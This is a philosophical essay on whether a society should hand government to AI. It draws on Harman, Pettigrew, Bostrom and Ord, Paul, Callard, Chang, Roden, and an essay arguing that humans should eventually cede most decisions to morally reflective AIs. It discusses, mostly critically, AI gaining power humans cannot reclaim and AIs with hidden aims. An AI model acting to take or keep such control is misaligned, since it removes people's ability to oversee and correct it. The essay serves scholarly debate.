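People often decide what to do by considering what they will later be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of wondering whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should conceive now, because she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman takes it as uncontroversial that the girl should wait.

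Some cases of bad reasoning are easy to explain because the later gladness is unreasonable or rests on a mistake. A drug might make people delighted with terrible choices, or an explorer might find misleading evidence that an expensive expedition had been worthwhile. But the girl's gladness would have neither fault. As a mother, she could admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child, and still reasonably prefer a world that contains the child she loves.

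Harman traces the reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If someone knows that her better-informed future self will believe a certain bridge is unsafe, she may as well believe it now, because both selves want to believe what is true and the truth about the bridge is the same for both. But reasonable preferences can differ between the two selves, because they depend partly on whom a person loves, and the girl doesn't yet love a child she hasn't conceived. It would be wrong for her to conceive now even though she would later be right to be glad that she did.

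Another of Harman's cases is closer to Nora's. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She knows that it would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would come to value these traits, but she now likes her tendency to challenge authority. Harman denies that her future gladness is a good argument for enlisting, although she admits that the fault in the argument is harder to see here than in the girl's case.

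She also discusses parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become. She thinks they can reasonably be glad of their decision even if an implant would have been better for everyone. The blog post *Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008) defends the idea that preference aims at the good just as belief aims at the truth, and accepts its counterintuitive implication for a similar case. On that view, the parents' preference would be a mistake if their child really would have been better off hearing. This disagreement matters little for the handover, because on either view the grandchildren could be glad of one that should never have happened.

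Harman also argues that an option can be unreasonable even if people will be glad whichever one they choose. If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that, but having a baby at fourteen is still unreasonable.

People also can't break such ties by asking which choice would make them gladder. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely manage both her work and her family. A fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, while if she didn't, she would be only mildly satisfied at having been prudent. This is a problem for Bykvist's proposal that people compare how much they would favour each life while living it. Nora's 14 for the handover might mean only that she would become more attached to AI government than she now is to self-government.

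The grandchildren might take their grandparents' refusal as an insult. Some deaf adults feel that curing deafness in babies implies their own lives are a mistake. Harman answers that we can value deaf adults as they are and still choose differently for a baby whom deafness hasn't yet shaped. Predecessors could likewise reject a handover without thinking less of the people who would grow up under it.

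Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually a good reason to believe a choice is right. Working on her paper really is the better option, which explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad. The gladness doesn't make the choice right. But the inference fails if she knows of something that would make her glad whether or not the choice was right. Harman lists four possibilities: the gladness might be unreasonable, or it might come from misleading evidence, attachment to someone, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two would apply to almost every successor. Without the handover, their friends and children might never have existed, and they would have grown up very different, if they existed at all.

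Some questions avoid this problem better than others. Harman (*Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, 2015) points out that a mother's love can make it reasonable for her to be glad she had her child, even when she would have been better off childless. So a couple deciding whether to have children might learn more by asking parents about sleep, money and loneliness than by asking whether they are glad they had children. In a town with an AI government, researchers could ask residents how long they wait for a hospital bed, or whether anyone has got an unfair decision changed.

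### Policies that create their own approval

Governments that try to influence people without forcing them face a version of the same problem. A nudge changes how people see their options, for example by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu, but leaves them free to choose any option. Thaler and Sunstein meant their "as judged by themselves" test to show which nudges are legitimate. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes a nudge to pass this test if people would be glad of it afterwards, supposing they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. He adds that they must be glad of the nudge itself and not only of its result, since someone who wants to run their own life may like the result and still resent being steered.

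Sunstein (2024) asks whether the judgment should come before or after the nudge, and what follows if the nudge makes people like a result they wouldn't have sought. One example is the man whose government manipulated him into adopting a child. Pettigrew now gives a milder version, in which an ordinary nudge is enough, and credits the objection to Paul and Sunstein. The nudge passes the test, but it serves an aim that the man acquired only through the nudge. More evidence and time to think wouldn't change the result, because he isn't making a mistake.

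If the government also had to ask the man beforehand, the nudge would fail. But approval both before and after can mislead as well, as Pettigrew shows with a different man, who scores the two lives as follows:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before he decides | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| Later, if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |

This man wants to adopt, would be glad that he had, and would slightly regret it if he hadn't. But adopting would leave him with a life he values at 12, when he could have had one he valued at 120. Pettigrew concludes that a nudge towards adopting would be wrong. Harman leaves open the principle that people should do something if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. That principle is false if Pettigrew is right and the man's scores at different times are comparable.

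Pettigrew would instead apply the test to the weighted averages he uses for a single person's choices. If the second man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. This is less than 120, so the nudge fails the test, as it should.

The first man is a harder case. He values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he was a father. With the same weights, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes. Pettigrew accepts this. The nudge would fail only if the man gave his present self at least about 97 per cent of the weight. A government policy that people opposed could therefore pass even this stricter test if they would come to love it enough. Harman's example of the mother of four makes this worrying, because great devotion may reflect attachment more than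 benefit.

Pettigrew recognises that governments will find it hard to learn what weights people use, and that many people have never settled on any. He thinks a government may then nudge them only towards aims they would have set for themselves. He worries that governments would otherwise gain the power to shape what their citizens want. His worry isn't about autonomy. On a common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims on reflection, as a man who loves his adopted child does. Pettigrew compares nudges towards other aims to party propaganda in schools. Such propaganda is wrong even if the pupils grow up happy with the party, so successors' approval can't answer this objection to an AI government that runs the schools.

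### How much approval proves

People's approval of a handover is weak evidence that it was good if they would have approved of a bad one too. Suppose someone thinks a handover is as likely to be good as bad, by some standard that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict, and that successors as a generation would approve of 95 per cent of good handovers and 90 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 of each, they would approve of 95 good handovers and 90 bad ones. Learning that they approve therefore raises the probability that the handover was good from 50 per cent to only 95/185, or about 51 per cent.

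Now suppose they would approve of only 20 per cent of bad handovers. Their approval then raises the probability that a handover is good to 95/115, or about 83 per cent. They approve of good handovers as often as before, so their approval is stronger evidence only because they would reject most bad ones.

The same figures show what their disapproval would be worth:

| Successors' verdict | Chance of this verdict if the handover is good | Chance if it is bad | Probability that it is good, given the verdict |
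|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, from people who rarely reject a bad handover | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Disapproval, from the same people | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Approval, from people who usually reject a bad handover | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Disapproval, from the same people | 5% | 80% | 6% |

Even when successors approve of nearly everything, their disapproval is some evidence of a bad handover, because it is twice as likely after a bad handover as after a good one.

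The approval of many people is stronger evidence than one person's only to the extent that they judge independently. If ten people judged the handover independently, each with the 95 and 90 per cent rates, and all ten approved, the probability that it was good would rise to about 63 per cent. More independent approvals would raise it further. But successors who went to the same schools and consulted the same AI wouldn't be judging independently. If all ten were repeating a single lesson, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one person's approval.

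Nobody knows the real rates, and they would differ from one kind of bad handover to another. People would probably notice if AI government made them hungry, however they had grown up. They might not notice, or might not mind, that nobody could remove the government any more. The sources of gladness that Harman describes would also raise the approval rate for bad handovers, since people make friends and have children under bad governments too.

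### The pull of the familiar

The predecessors have the opposite problem, because they have known only human government and might reject almost any alternative. Suppose they would reject 90 per cent of bad handovers and 80 per cent of good ones. If we start from even odds again, their rejection raises the probability that a handover is bad to 90/170, or about 53 per cent. We would learn more from their acceptance. They would accept 20 per cent of good handovers and 10 per cent of bad ones, so the probability that the handover was good would rise to 20/30, or about 67 per cent.

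Knowing both verdicts needn't help much either. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the chance that predecessors reject a good handover and successors approve it is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 per cent. For a bad handover, the chance is 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 per cent. Given both verdicts, the probability that the handover is good is then 76/157, or about 48 per cent, which is almost what it was before either verdict was known.

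Familiarity can strongly affect what people prefer. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep what they had, such as equipment they had bought to suit their supply. But Bostrom and Ord cite a large body of research that suggests a widespread status quo bias, by which they mean an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

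Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias and apply it to genetic engineering that would safely make everyone more intelligent. Many people expect this to do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask whether making everyone less intelligent would be better. Most opponents would say no, which means they think the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Very few levels can have that property, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours did. People who reject a change in both directions therefore need to explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

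We can apply the same test to the share of public decisions that AI systems make. Someone who opposes raising that share passes if they want to lower it. Bostrom and Ord accept that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in this way, because he opposes genetic enhancement and also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. But someone who wants the share to stay exactly where it is needs a reason for keeping it there.

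There are sometimes good reasons to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord mention the cost of switching, which may be why the United States is right not to adopt the metric system even if it is better. Evolution may already have found the best value for some biological traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. Some people also hold that we have no duty to create people with better lives, only to benefit those who will exist anyway. And a change may risk large losses for small gains. Risk is the obvious reason to refuse a permanent handover, because a society that waits can still agree to it later.

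Bostrom and Ord reply that a change can also turn out much better than anyone expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen poetry, music or humour. This is a fair warning against counting only the dangers. But we are the tribe's successors, so our delight in poetry is another case of people approving of the change that produced them.

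Their second test takes account of costs and risks. Suppose a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe gene therapy can permanently make up the loss. People should surely take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for taking the therapy would be strong even if there had never been any poison.

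The parallel for AI might be a computer failure that shuts down some of a government's systems, so that officials give extra tasks to the remaining ones. Once the failed systems are working again, AI will be making more decisions than before the failure. But it wouldn't be absurd for officials to take the extra tasks back, and an opponent of a handover could readily recommend it. So the second test is a much weaker challenge to opponents of a handover than to opponents of higher intelligence.

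Even the first test covers only part of the dispute. It applies to things that come in degrees, such as how many permits an AI decides, but not to whether a council can dismiss the AI. Bostrom and Ord limit the test to consequences, so it doesn't address the objection that people are entitled to govern themselves. They also say it is less conclusive about very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one.

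Successors can take the test too. The grandchildren could ask whether they would like the AI to have still more power, or somewhat less. If they judged the amount their grandparents handed over to be exactly right, familiarity might explain their approval as well as it explains their grandparents' refusal.

### Acting on the values one has

Predecessors who accept all this might still say that they can act only on their current desires and values. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, thinks we may have no alternative when we decide about radical enhancement, meaning technology that would raise human abilities far beyond their present limits. People who lived for centuries might judge their lives by standards we don't share, and a society full of such people might be glad of a policy that its earlier citizens would have regretted.

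Part of the case for this is that the alternatives are weak. The writer Ted Chu thinks humanity's cosmic purpose is to create beings far superior to itself, and that human happiness matters only as a means to that. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this purpose if it serves nothing they already value, and doubts that a goal could bind people regardless of what they want. The philosopher Nicholas Agar appeals to values that humans share as a species. Blackford thinks these values leave many questions open and may not include staying as we are.

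We can ask the same about values that people will have only later. If predecessors defer to their grandchildren, they presumably do so because they already care what their grandchildren think. This seems right, but it shows only that predecessors choose by their own present values, not what those values favour. Blackford points out that most people's present values include some openness to change, including change in those values. Someone can therefore act on their present values without trying to preserve all of them. For example, a predecessor who wants humans in charge may also want her grandchildren to be free to disagree with her.

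A more direct reply is that later reasons can count now, whether or not people care about them yet. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that future reasons sometimes have authority when we deliberate. For example, a young man who doesn't care what happens to him at seventy still seems to have a reason to pay into a pension, because he will need the money then.

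This reply is hard to reject for pensions, but a handover is different. The young man will need money at seventy whatever he does now, whereas the grandchildren will want AI government only if their predecessors introduce it. Predecessors can accept that they must provide for needs their grandchildren will have in any case, such as food and a habitable planet, but deny that they must satisfy a preference they could avoid creating. But the same argument applies to the grandchildren's attachment to self-government, which would also depend on what their predecessors did.

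History gives us a different reason to distrust present values. As Blackford notes, if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. Even with perfect forecasts, they might have chosen badly because of their values. But we are the ones who welcome these changes, and if they hadn't happened, we might be just as glad. To show that our ancestors would have been wrong, we need a reason that doesn't depend on our having grown up later. In the case of war, the number of people killed is such a reason, and many of our ancestors could have recognised it.

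Blackford recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, pausing to assess the results and decide whether to continue. The town council's five steps show how this can go wrong, since members whose values had changed would have been pleased at every pause. The pauses would be more useful if people who hadn't been through the change also took part.

### What would make a verdict informative

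The most important unknown about successors is how often they would approve of a bad handover. Researchers could estimate this roughly from an AI government's mistakes. Suppose a flood defence fails, or a new payment system leaves pensioners without money for a month, and auditors who don't rely on the AI establish that the AI was at fault. If 90 per cent of people approved of its work on the project before the audit and 90 per cent still do afterwards, their approval is worth very little. If the figure falls to 20 per cent, they are probably judging the results. This would test their judgment only on harms that everyone recognises, but people who still approve despite those would probably also approve despite less obvious ones.

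Approval is also worth more from people who know the alternatives. If some towns kept human government, people who had grown up under AI government could live in one for a few years and then say which they preferred. Those who chose to move might already have been unhappy, so researchers could offer places by lottery and compare the winners with the applicants who lost. They would also have to offer people from human-run towns places under AI government, because those people would be used to their own system too.

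For people's approval to count as evidence, they need to be able to say no and to hear from others who do. A government that punishes its critics will get high approval in surveys whatever people think. Secret ballots address the fear of punishment, but they can't help someone who has never come across an argument against the government. That person would need newspapers and schools that the AI doesn't control. If voters can also dismiss the AI, and have sometimes rejected its proposals, their continued support is better evidence than support from people who have never refused it anything.

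The predecessors' verdict is more informative if it varies with the proposal. If 90 per cent of voters reject an AI government that nobody can dismiss, and 90 per cent also reject one that voters can dismiss at any time, they are probably reacting to the idea of AI government in general. Suppose instead that predecessors would reject 90 per cent of bad handovers but only 30 per cent of good ones. Their rejection would then raise the probability that a handover was bad from 50 to 75 per cent. Voters could also judge a set of real decisions without knowing which ones an AI had made. This would reduce the effect of familiarity, although voters who rated the AI's decisions higher could still, without contradiction, want humans to make them.

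Most of this is possible only while a handover is partial or reversible. After a complete and permanent handover, people would have no human-run towns to try and no vote on dismissing the AI. Successors who had learned from childhood to approve might still come to object. Their objection would be better evidence than their approval, but they could no longer act on it.

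## Other grounds for choosing: discovery, aspiration and commitment

Philosophers have also proposed several ways to choose well without knowing how anyone will value the result. Most of these proposals are meant for individuals, and they change when a whole society has to use them.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's solution keeps the usual calculation but changes its inputs. She argues that a couple who can't know what being parents will be worth to them can still know how much they want to find out. In her 2014 book, quoted in *Choosing to be changed*, she writes that "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". Paul calls this choosing on the basis of revelation. A couple who would rather not find out can rationally stay childless on the same basis.

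In the earlier example, the couple should have a child if *x*, the unknown value of what parenthood is like, is more than 15. Paul in effect replaces *x* with the value of discovering what it is like. The couple can now do the sum, but they would enter the same number whether they were going to love parenthood or hate it.

The proposal works best for people who mainly want the experience. *Choosing to be changed* describes a woman who considers becoming a soldier to find out what battle is like. She has no patriotic or family reason to enlist, so she is right to decide based on her curiosity. The paper contrasts her with Julia, a doctor in a small English town who may volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia might go to discover how it would change her, but she also has a reason to go because she values helping people in need. That reason doesn't depend on what the work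 will feel like or whether it will change her values.

Curiosity looks worse as a reason when other people bear the consequences. If a husband asked his wife why she had married him, "to find out what it would be like" would be a poor answer, and a child could fairly expect a better answer from a parent too. Paul could reply, as *Transformative Experience* suggests, that this is a moral complaint and applies just as much to people who choose out of ordinary self-interest. That reply is fair, and she never said that curiosity should be anyone's only reason. But discovery still can't justify a choice to the other people it affects. Chang also finds it odd to treat having a child as a way of gaining knowledge, when the main question is whether to bring someone into the world.

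The proposal also has trouble when both futures are unknown. If the couple were choosing between having a child and joining a monastery, each option would offer a discovery. They might be more curious about one, but curiosity about a life is not evidence that it will go well. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that choosing for discovery's sake provides no way to value one discovery more than another.

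Both problems are worse for a handover. Curiosity about what would happen would hardly justify the decision to the people who were outvoted. Many of the people affected also wouldn't discover how their values had changed, because the voters' grandchildren would grow up under AI government and have no earlier values to compare with their own. Keeping control might offer discovery too, since a self-governing society with very capable AI would be unlike any that has existed, and discovery would then be a reason for either choice.

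If curiosity does count, it favours a trial over a permanent handover. A trial in one town would satisfy much of that curiosity with less sacrifice, and people could still find out what they might become by governing themselves. *Choosing to be changed* accepts that discovery can break a tie between options that a person's other values support equally, so discovery might reasonably decide which of two willing towns went first.

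### Working towards a value one only partly grasps

Callard's alternative starts from the fact that people often work at learning to care about something, which she calls aspiration. One of her examples is about two students in a music class. Katsafanas (2019) calls them Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad only wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she also wants to love music for its own sake. She doesn't love it yet, so she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, and she can't say exactly what she hopes to find in the music.

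Callard thinks Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, a provisional one with two sides. One side appeals to her as she is now, through the grade and the chocolate, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. Jane can therefore act rationally before she fully understands the value she is pursuing. Callard treats parenthood similarly. According to *Transformative Experience*, she points out that people often spend a long time thinking and learning about it before they decide to go ahead, so the decision is part of a longer process of change.

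Katsafanas doubts that explaining this takes a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he got fitter, running hurt less and he noticed more to enjoy in it, until he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed. He adds that people seldom understand their goals completely. Someone arguing with a friend may not realise that an old resentment is driving them, but they still know roughly what they are doing.

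This objection does little to weaken Callard's practical advice. If ordinary reasons can justify Jane's efforts, then working towards a value she only partly grasps is even less mysterious than Callard supposed. A bigger problem is that aspiring to a value doesn't show that it is worth acquiring, since someone could work just as hard at learning to love gambling. Jane has some evidence that music is worth learning to love, because people she respects love it and can partly explain why.

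A society would find it harder to aspire to a handover to AI. Jane does the work herself and will be the one who appreciates the music. People who voted for AI government so that their grandchildren would come to value it would be more like parents who sign a child up for violin lessons.

Still, people can aspire to values that others will hold more fully. Parents who are ashamed of a prejudice they grew up with and have never quite lost may take great care to raise their children without it. They are surely working towards a value they hold imperfectly themselves. This is aspiration because they already see something wrong with their own attitude. The abstract of Callard's 2016 paper *Proleptic Reasons*, on PhilPeople, likewise describes someone who is aware of a defect in her appreciation of a value and feels the need to improve.

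Most of the predecessors in the original example don't feel this way. They want humans in charge and see nothing wrong with that. A few might suspect that their attachment to human government is only habit, and they could try to overcome it by studying an AI's decisions and asking whether they would have done better. But they can't aspire on behalf of neighbours who have no such doubts. Those neighbours might have an aspiration of their own, such as becoming a people who govern themselves more wisely.

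Katsafanas also notes that all Callard's aspirants have models to learn from. Jane, for example, can sit next to a music lover at a concert, but predecessors have no such models for life after a handover. Jane can also drop the class if symphonies still bore her after a year.

### Creating a reason by committing

In Baumann's example, Simone has no reason to prefer life with a child to life without one, and calling the two lives "on a par" doesn't help her choose. Chang thinks Simone can settle the matter herself by committing to one of them.

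To see whether two options are on a par or exactly equal, Chang suggests improving one of them slightly. If having a child and staying childless were exactly equal, adding a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option. For many people, neither life is better to begin with, and the nanny wouldn't make having a child better. Chang concludes that the two lives are on a par for them.

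Someone in this position can put their will behind some feature of one option, such as the bond between parent and child. In Chang's view, this commitment creates a new reason for that option, which may then be the one best supported by reasons. It also changes the person before any baby arrives, because they have become someone for whom that bond counts for more. Picking an option arbitrarily, or having children because all one's friends are doing it, doesn't create this new reason.

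Most theories of rational choice deny that choosing something can create a reason to choose it. Otherwise, as the philosopher Jerry Cohen objected to a related view, a mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang replies that a commitment can settle a choice only when a person's other reasons have failed to settle it. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment to parenthood could make it the right choice. This answers the mafioso objection, but it won't persuade philosophers who deny that the will can create reasons.

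Chang's proposal explains how a hard choice can be more than arbitrary, but it doesn't determine which option to choose. Simone could commit to either life, and either commitment would give her the reason she lacked.

A town couldn't commit so easily. In a town of 100 voters, 45 might think human control is clearly better, 25 might think AI government is clearly better, and 30 might think the two are on a par. If those 30 all commit to AI government, it wins by 55 votes to 45. But the 45 opponents haven't put their will behind AI government, so on Chang's account they have no new reason to want it. The mayor may bind them legally by signing the papers, but cannot commit for them in Chang's sense.

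Her condition creates a further difficulty because it concerns the reasons people actually have, not the ones they think they have. The 30 voters can create a reason only if human control and AI government really are on a par. The other 70 deny this, so the town would have to resolve its main disagreement before anyone's commitment could help.

People sometimes commit together, as spouses do when they marry. If almost everyone debated a handover and then chose to commit to it, it would have this kind of support. Their grandchildren would still inherit someone else's commitment, and could make it their own only if they were free to refuse it.

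### Creating posthumans in order to judge them

The philosopher David Roden treats ignorance of what posthumans would be like as a reason to create them. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) asks how people should judge posthumans. He defines them as descendants of humanity, including machines, that technology has changed so much that they can live and multiply outside human society. An AI that needs people to build it, maintain it and supply its power doesn't qualify, though an AI government that could do without people altogether would.

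Roden thinks people face an impasse. Their technology may produce posthumans, so it would be irresponsible to ignore what those posthumans' lives would be like. But posthumans might differ so much from humans that nobody could judge their lives beforehand. He resolves the impasse with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People ought to evaluate the posthumans that their technology might produce.
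2. The features that matter for this evaluation will emerge only as the technology develops, so nobody can predict them.
3. People will therefore be in a better position to evaluate posthumans once some exist.
4. So people have an interest in creating posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves.

To support the second step, Roden points to the nineteenth-century logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Programming languages build on their work, but no forecaster at the time could have foreseen its effect on the world. This is a good example of how far predictions can fail, but it doesn't show that people can't judge anything in advance.

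The last step of the argument is the weakest. Wanting to know something gives people an interest in whatever would reveal it, but that interest may be small compared with others. A doctor may want to know how a disease progresses without treatment and still have no good reason to withhold the treatment. People's duty to evaluate posthumans also comes from the chance that people will create some, so if they could avoid creating any, they would have much less to evaluate.

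Roden would answer that they may not be able to. According to a review of his later book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people will probably identify the dangerous technologies too late, and stopping all technological progress is unrealistic. This is a reason to expect posthumans and prepare for them, but the risk of creating them by accident isn't a reason to create them on purpose.

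Knowledge is also worth more if people can act on it. Suppose AI government is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and keeping human control is worth 0. If a society can go back when AI government turns out badly, losing only 10 in total, trying it has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10) = 45. If the society can't go back, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, no better than keeping control. People learn the same thing in both cases, but in the second they can't use it. Creating posthumans would usually resemble the second case, because undoing it could mean destroying beings with lives of their own.

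Roden considers the objection that caution should rule out such experiments. He replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving a technology up. A more moderate rule would require some evidence of danger, and he thinks such evidence will appear only when a technology is about to produce posthumans. He concludes that trying to create them is compatible with moderate caution, which is a weaker claim than that people should try. If the evidence does appear just before posthumans do, people could also develop the technology to that point, examine the evidence, and then stop.

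Someone would still have to judge posthumans once they existed. Humans might not understand them, and humans who became posthuman to understand them would judge by their new values. The review also raises the possibility that posthumans could act intelligently without being moral agents, in which case we might learn little from their own approval. Roden hopes that the change would be gradual and that some beings could think in both the old way and the new one.

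Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, had offered a milder answer. He argued that people can understand posthumans by taking part in the change to some degree, for example by testing enhancements, making new kinds of art or exploring the possibilities in fiction. We can judge the posthuman, he wrote, if we are already "becoming just a little posthuman". In a handover, this would mean having some officials work closely with AI and report back to people who don't. The officials' values might shift as they did this, so their reports would be most useful while they could still explain them in terms the others accepted.

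### Trusting AIs that revise their values

Another proposal is to let AI do the judging. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The blogger argues that such AIs could be wiser, kinder and much faster than human leaders, and that our society, like past ones, is probably making terrible moral mistakes. AI advisers might not be enough to prevent them, because people tend to ignore moral advice they don't like. Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

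Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. The author expects that if humans stay in charge, nobody will guide the future by moral values, and guesses that such a future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. These guesses affect whether a handover is worth the risk. Suppose a handover would lead to either the best future or a worthless one. If the human-run future is worth 1 per cent of the best, a handover with a 2 per cent chance of success has the higher expected value, but if the human-run future is worth half as much as the best, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

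The essay doesn't recommend an immediate handover. It sets six conditions:

| Condition | What people should look for first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from how they behave when they could misbehave or from studying their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and some moral views that people don't already hold |
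| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising their values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and far more than humans have before AIs make most of them |
| Testing | Good results on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then a period of advising humans on large ones |

Bentham's Bulldog thought in June 2026 that AIs were not yet coherent enough. Several of the conditions would be sensible for any transfer of power to AI. They also require someone to make a decision at some point. According to the essay, even a gradual handover would probably include identifiable steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system.

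One worry is that AIs might reason their way to a future that people would find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, unless someone locks them in, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. On this view, a future that seems strange to us is not a problem specific to handing decisions over to AIs. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that distant descendants will share all their values. But people may also care about how values change. They might accept almost any view their descendants reached by arguing among themselves, and still object to one an AI had reached for them.

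The essay also suggests a deal in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. People on Earth would go on governing themselves, so the deal would answer much of the predecessors' objection, but only by dropping the part of the handover they most object to.

Another reply is that people have reason to do what they would want after more reflection. In the essay's example, someone about to drink from a glass would put it down if they knew it was poisoned. But the drinker already wanted to stay alive and only lacked a fact, so the example doesn't show that people should follow a process of reflection that would replace their basic aims. Bentham's Bulldog would say that they should if the new aims are objectively right, since a moral truth is by definition something people ought to care about.

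People often trust a method without knowing what it will produce. Patients can sensibly trust medical trials in this way because doctors can check whether treatments that did well in trials go on to help people. Moral reflection has no such independent check. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics doesn't seem verifiable in the way many other subjects are, but still thinks AIs that can answer its hardest questions are a realistic prospect. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans. Philosophers could recognise clear arguments and spot bad ones, but they disagree about many of the questions the AIs would have to answer, so they couldn't check whether the answers were right.

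If there are moral truths and AIs can find them, the handover puzzle has an answer that doesn't depend on whose preferences count. People would still need some way to tell that the AIs had found them. The essay suggests asking AIs that have already shown they are good at philosophy, an approach that relies entirely on that earlier test. It also suggests requiring AIs from several companies to agree, mainly to stop any one company from seizing power. Their agreement would be weaker evidence of moral truth if they had all learned from the same human writing.

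If there are no moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to act on a compromise between the views that humans would reach after ideal reflection. The essay describes a parliament of moral theories, in which a theory that half of people would end up accepting gets half the seats. But people's conclusions may depend on the values they start with. Suppose that after ideal reflection, 70 per cent of the predecessors would still want humans in charge, but only 20 per cent of their grandchildren, raised under AI government, would. The parliament would then keep humans in charge only if its seats were based on the predecessors' conclusions. The AIs would have to know whose reflection to use, which is the question the method was supposed to settle. The method avoids that question only if both groups would eventually reach the same view, and the essay gives no strong reason to expect this.

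The conditions are also in tension. People would test the AIs' values before the handover, but AIs that were free to revise their values might hold very different ones fifty years later. The coherence condition allows only changes made for good reasons, but by then people might have learned from the AIs what counts as a good reason.

For this reason, being able to reverse a handover matters more than the essay's comparison with chess suggests. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, but also questions whether human power that might later pass to AIs is any safer than AI power that might later pass back to humans, since humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. That is true, and human leaders might refuse to hand over power even when they should. But AIs far more capable than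 humans could probably stop humans from taking power back, while humans would find it harder to resist such AIs.
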